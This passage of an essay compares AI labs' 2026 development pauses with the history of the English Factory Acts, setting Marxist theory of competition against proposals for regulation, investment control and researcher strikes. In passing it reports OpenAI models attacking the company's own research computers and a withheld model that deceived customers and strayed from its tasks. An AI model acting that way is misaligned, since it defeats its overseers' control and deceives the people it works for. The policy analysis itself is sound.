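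A Marxist can easily accept this explanation. A car company that stops its assembly line to repair a dangerous robot is protecting its capital and is still competing. OpenAI's models had attacked the company's own research computers, so it had selfish reasons to repair the fault. Keeping its staff was another reason to pause. Several senior safety people had recently left, and Andrew Freedman of the non-profit Fathom told Axios that more researchers would have followed them without a pause.

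GPT-6.1 Astra is harder for the Marxist account to explain. OpenAI had a finished model and lost perhaps a month of sales by not releasing it. Roodman and Bye's estimate of how fast new capabilities lose their price implies that a lab six weeks behind a rival can charge about 40 per cent less. OpenAI accepted some risk of that kind although no law required it to. But customers don't want agents that deceive them and stray from their tasks, so the model might have sold badly or damaged the company's reputation.

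Accidents explain Anthropic's delay in November less well, because Amodei said that no incident had prompted it. The delay was probably easier because Anthropic was level with OpenAI at the front and had plenty of cash from a share sale eleven days earlier. Investors have the most influence over a firm that still needs their money. But Anthropic's strength can't fully explain the delay, since the company was also strong in August, when it saw no need to pause.

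The company's shares rose 15.9 per cent on the day of the announcement. One day's trading in a newly listed company is weak evidence, and other news may have moved the price. Still, AI stocks had fallen in September, after the heads of several labs called for the whole industry to slow down. Investors may care more about a general slowdown, which would reduce everybody's sales, than about a six-week pause at one firm. If so, investors oppose the collective restraint that Marxists consider necessary at least as much as they oppose restraint by a single firm, which Marxists consider hopeless.

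The timing also suits a company that expects regulation. Lotz (2026), in *Anthropic CEO delays model training, urges AI guardrails*, noted that the balance of power in Washington was about to shift and that calls for restrictions were growing. In his November essay, Amodei presented Anthropic's voluntary actions as first steps towards following the law he was proposing. Mowshowitz (2026), in *On Dario’s Second Pacing the Frontier Essay*, reports with approval that Amodei did not ask for federal rules that override the states' or for protection from lawsuits. A company that only wanted to head off a stricter law would normally ask for both. Amodei wants states to remain free to go further in most areas, and wants companies to stay liable for harm even when they have followed the rules.

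It is not yet known whether the restraint will collapse. *Comments on Anthropic's Strategy* (CA23, 2026), published the day before the announcement, argues that Anthropic's real plan is to race to the most capable AI it can control and then use its lead for safety research. It predicts that the lead will be less than a month. If that is right, a six-week delay is a larger sacrifice than it looks, and the company will be under great pressure to end it in January. The informative test would be whether Anthropic keeps holding back if a competitor releases a better model before Anthropic has finished its safety work.

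So far, no lab that stopped for a few weeks has lost its place at the frontier, which counts against the premise. Competition evidently doesn't destroy firms for restraint on that scale. The premise does fairly well for the field as a whole, which didn't slow down. While OpenAI was repairing its training systems, Anthropic was developing its models about twice as fast as the year before. Pausing lets a careful lab protect the world from its own mistakes for as long as the pause lasts, which is worth something, but not from its competitors' mistakes.

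### Would a slowdown protect the leaders?

Critics say that a slower pace would help the companies asking for it. In *How an 'AI freeze' could make big AI companies bigger*, Allyn (2026) reports their fear that a slowdown would consolidate the frontier labs' power just as many others are trying to catch up. In *Who Should Pace the Frontier?*, Karpf (2026) agrees with Amodei that commercial incentives can drive a race to the bottom, but points out that Amodei's company was winning the race and about to sell shares on the promise of a $30 trillion market. Karpf concludes that someone else should set the pace, and his argument doesn't require doubting Amodei's sincerity.

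Mark Zuckerberg told Axios that he was "more worried about centralization" than about any of the specific risks others discuss. His company was trying to catch up, so he stood to gain from that opinion as much as Amodei did from the opposite one.

Whether a slowdown entrenches the leaders depends on its design. If only the leaders slow down, challengers gain on them. If a law stops every model at a certain level of capability until its developer can show that it is safe, the leaders have to stop first and everybody else can catch up. A law is more likely to entrench the leaders if it forbids new training runs outright, which leaves each company where it was, or if it imposes large fixed costs. If evaluators and paperwork cost every developer $50 million a year, Anthropic would pay less than 0.1% of its revenue at its third-quarter rate of sales, while a start-up with revenue of $100 million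 would pay half.

Amodei's proposals contain some of each. He would block the training or release of models that pass certain thresholds "without corresponding improvements in safety and security", which would bind Anthropic early. The compulsory audits and evaluators would burden small companies more, unless the law exempted those companies. In September he acknowledged that people accuse Anthropic of regulatory capture, or shaping the rules to suit itself. He responded mainly by starting with a step that bound only Anthropic. That is a fair reply to the charge of hypocrisy, but it doesn't settle who would gain from the law.

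Marx thought regulation favoured large firms. He wrote in *Capital* that extending the Factory Acts to all trades sped up the replacement of small workshops by large factories, which could more easily afford to comply. He still supported the Acts. On a Marxist view, concentration is likely with or without regulation, and workers are better off if the resulting large firms have to obey some rules.

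The labs can't simply agree among themselves to slow down. Amodei described some useful kinds of coordination as "legally challenging" and in need of government support, and he was probably thinking of antitrust law. American courts usually treat an agreement among competitors to limit output as illegal whatever its purpose. In 1978 a society of engineers told the Supreme Court that its ban on competitive bidding was justified because price competition would lead to careless work and endanger the public. The Court held that this was no defence, because Congress had decided in favour of competition and a profession could not exempt itself by arguing that competition was dangerous.

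Antitrust law still allows companies to lobby together for legislation, and each can slow down on its own in the hope that others will follow. That may be one reason the lab heads held their discussion in public essays. In the United States today, the Blackburn mill-owners who all agreed to shorten working time would have risked an antitrust case. The competitive pressure that Marx called the "coercive laws of competition" is thus partly the result of legislation. A legislature can amend an antitrust statute, so this obstacle is much easier to remove than the ones Marx had in mind.

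### How Parliament bound the mill-owners

Marxists don't expect better executives or promises to solve the problem. Marx's example of what can work is the English Factory Acts, which he follows in *Capital* through about fifty years of failure, evasion and amendment.

Between 1802 and 1833, Parliament passed five laws on factory labour but voted no money to enforce them. Factory owners ignored the laws. The White House accord has a similar weakness because it relies on companies to police themselves.

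The Act of 1833 covered most textile mills and created state-paid inspectors. Young people between 13 and 18 could work up to twelve hours a day, and younger children about eight, at any time between half past five in the morning and half past eight at night. A mill could therefore run for fifteen hours, and its owner could start and stop each group of workers at different times, a practice known as relays. An inspector who found a boy at a machine at seven in the evening could not tell whether he had started at noon or at dawn.

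Owners who obeyed the law then became its allies and petitioned Parliament about the immoral competition of rivals who broke it. Whether or not they had become kinder, they were now paying for shorter hours and gained from making everyone else pay too. AI companies that accept outside evaluators may come to feel the same way about those that don't.

In 1844 Parliament dealt with the relays. Everyone's hours now counted from the moment the first young worker started in the morning, by a public clock such as the one at the nearest railway station, and everyone had to take meals at the same time. The law also limited adult women to twelve hours for the first time. Men's hours fell as well, because most mills could not run without women and children. (In exchange, owners obtained the right to employ children from the age of eight instead of nine.)

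Workers had been campaigning for a ten-hour day for years, and in 1847 they won it for women and young people, with help from landowners who resented the manufacturers for winning free trade in grain. The MP who took the bill through Parliament, John Fielden, owned one of the largest cotton firms in the country. He could not have brought a ten-hour day to the whole trade by shortening hours in his own mills, but he helped to do so as a legislator.

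Many of the other owners fought back by cutting wages, and after the workers' movement suffered a political defeat in 1848, they openly brought back relays. Local magistrates were often mill-owners themselves. Marx describes a Stockport spinner called Eskrigge, who asked an inspector to approve a relay scheme and was refused. Some months later, another spinner came before the magistrates for using the same scheme. Eskrigge led the bench that acquitted him, then introduced the scheme in his own mill. In February 1850, one of the highest courts in England ruled that the wording of the 1844 Act did not prevent relays.

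Workers held angry meetings across Lancashire and Yorkshire, and the inspectors warned the government that hostility between the classes had become dangerous. Some owners complained too, because mills in country districts couldn't find enough people to run relays, so the court's decision gave an advantage to their competitors in the towns.

The compromise of August 1850 finally worked because it was easy to check. Women and young people could work only between six in the morning and six in the evening, with an hour and a half for meals, and had to stop at two on Saturdays. The legal hours filled the permitted period exactly, so an inspector only had to see whether anyone was working after six. In return, workers worked half an hour longer on weekdays. Parliament closed the same loophole for children in 1853.

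Anthropic's new waiting period looks more like the law of 1833. Lotz reports that after training a model that "advances the frontier", the company will wait 14 days before using it in research on better models. Anthropic decides which models advance the frontier, and its researchers can keep using the previous model during the wait. A limit on the total computing power a company may use for training would be closer to the law of 1850, because an inspector with access to the meters could check it without having to judge anyone's intentions.

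The Factory Acts are good evidence that competing firms can operate under a limit that binds them all. The textile trades prospered in the 1850s, as Marx acknowledged, while firms continued to compete. With fewer hours to use, owners competed by buying faster machines and making people work harder. A limit on how long AI companies may train their models would similarly give them a reason to find more efficient methods, and those might end up making dangerous models cheaper.

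Parliament had no power over mills in France or Massachusetts. British owners warned that foreigners would take their trade, but Britain was so far ahead that it could take the risk. The United States has a smaller lead in AI. A country can still set conditions on what foreigners sell there. In 1912 the American government put so high a tax on matches made with white phosphorus, which rotted match workers' jaws, that they were too expensive to sell, and banned imports. Several European countries had agreed to a ban by treaty in 1906. Manufacturers already had a safe substitute, which made these measures much easier.

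An American law could similarly require tests of any model that a Chinese company sells to American customers, and forbid cloud companies from running models that fail. It couldn't do much about weights that people have already downloaded. It would have no effect on a model that a foreign lab trains and uses at home, which is where an accident like the one in July would start.

### Controlling investment

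John Ganz wants society to coordinate investment, which goes further than limiting how firms invest. Keynes, who was not a Marxist, also thought that only "a somewhat comprehensive socialisation of investment" would bring anything close to full employment. Governments could coordinate AI investment in milder or stronger ways, such as licensing large data centres, directing bank lending, buying controlling shares in the labs, or running a single public developer that decided each year how much computing power to spend on capabilities and how much on safety.

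Investment control is the only proposal here that acts directly on accumulation. It would address a weakness of the Factory Acts, which limited working hours but didn't stop firms from expanding, as the richer mill-owners of Blackburn showed. A public authority that decided how many chips each lab could buy would remove much of the advantage of getting ahead.

It would also make the government responsible for the consequences of slowing down. According to Axios' *AI labs face prisoner's dilemma as momentum grows for safety slowdown* (2026), in July about 40 per cent of the American stock market depended on expectations about AI. The Council on Foreign Relations cites a projection that AI spending could reach 2.5 per cent of the country's output in 2027. An authority that halved that spending would cause a recession unless it found something else to invest in. Ganz could answer that finding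 other investments is the planners' job. But officials who had to face voters during the change might abandon it as quickly as any chief executive would.

Even socialists don't always appeal to the state first. Axios reported that Bernie Sanders, the democratic socialist senator, called on the heads of AI companies to pause AI development. A Marxist who took the theory literally would say he should have appealed to the state instead, although public pressure on executives can also build support for a law.

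A government that controlled investment at home could affect foreign labs through the money and chips they need from its country. Beyond that, it would have to negotiate. Negotiation might be simpler than it is now if both governments controlled their labs, because each could make promises on its labs' behalf and neither would need to worry that an unknown start-up would ignore the deal. But if the talks failed, each government would also have every lab in its country at its disposal. Bukharin thought this kind of concentration moved competition from the market to the state and made it more dangerous.

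### Stopping work

Workers' agitation carried the ten-hour law through Parliament and rescued part of it in 1850. People who work at AI labs have also begun to act together, though in an unusual way. In July 2026, more than 1,100 of them signed a statement asking the US government to support an international effort to pace AI development. The AI Daily Brief's *The AI Industry Asks Government to Slow It Down* (2026) lists Amodei, chief scientists and company founders among the signatories. It also lists criticisms of the statement, including that the industry was asking Washington to stop work that AI companies could in theory stop on their own.

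Employers did not usually sign the Lancashire spinners' petitions. When an employer does sign, the government learns what the industry would accept, but the petition puts no pressure on the employer. Most lab researchers also own shares in their company, so they might lose a great deal of money if AI development slowed. Shorter hours let the spinners get home earlier, whereas most of the benefit from a slower AI race would go to strangers.

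But researchers have more power than spinners did because they are so hard to replace. Staff brought Sam Altman back to OpenAI in 2023 by threatening to leave, and if Freedman is right, the fear of departures helped bring about the August pause. Researchers who leave a careless lab for a careful one strengthen the careful lab, but those who leave the industry give up most of their influence over what happens next. A strike would keep researchers in their jobs and let them set conditions, such as independent inspection or a limit on using AI to design its successor.

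METR's researchers believed that much of Anthropic's increase in speed came from AI, so lab employees may not have long to try a strike. A lab that expected a strike would have an extra reason to automate its research quickly.

Workers could in principle act across borders, which Parliament could not. British trade unionists helped to found the First International in 1864 partly because employers were bringing in foreign workers to break strikes. If the staff of every American lab stopped work together, none of those labs would gain on the others, but Chinese labs would gain on all of them unless their researchers stopped too. China allows no trade unions outside the official federation, so anyone at DeepSeek or Moonshot who tried to organise such a stoppage could be imprisoned.
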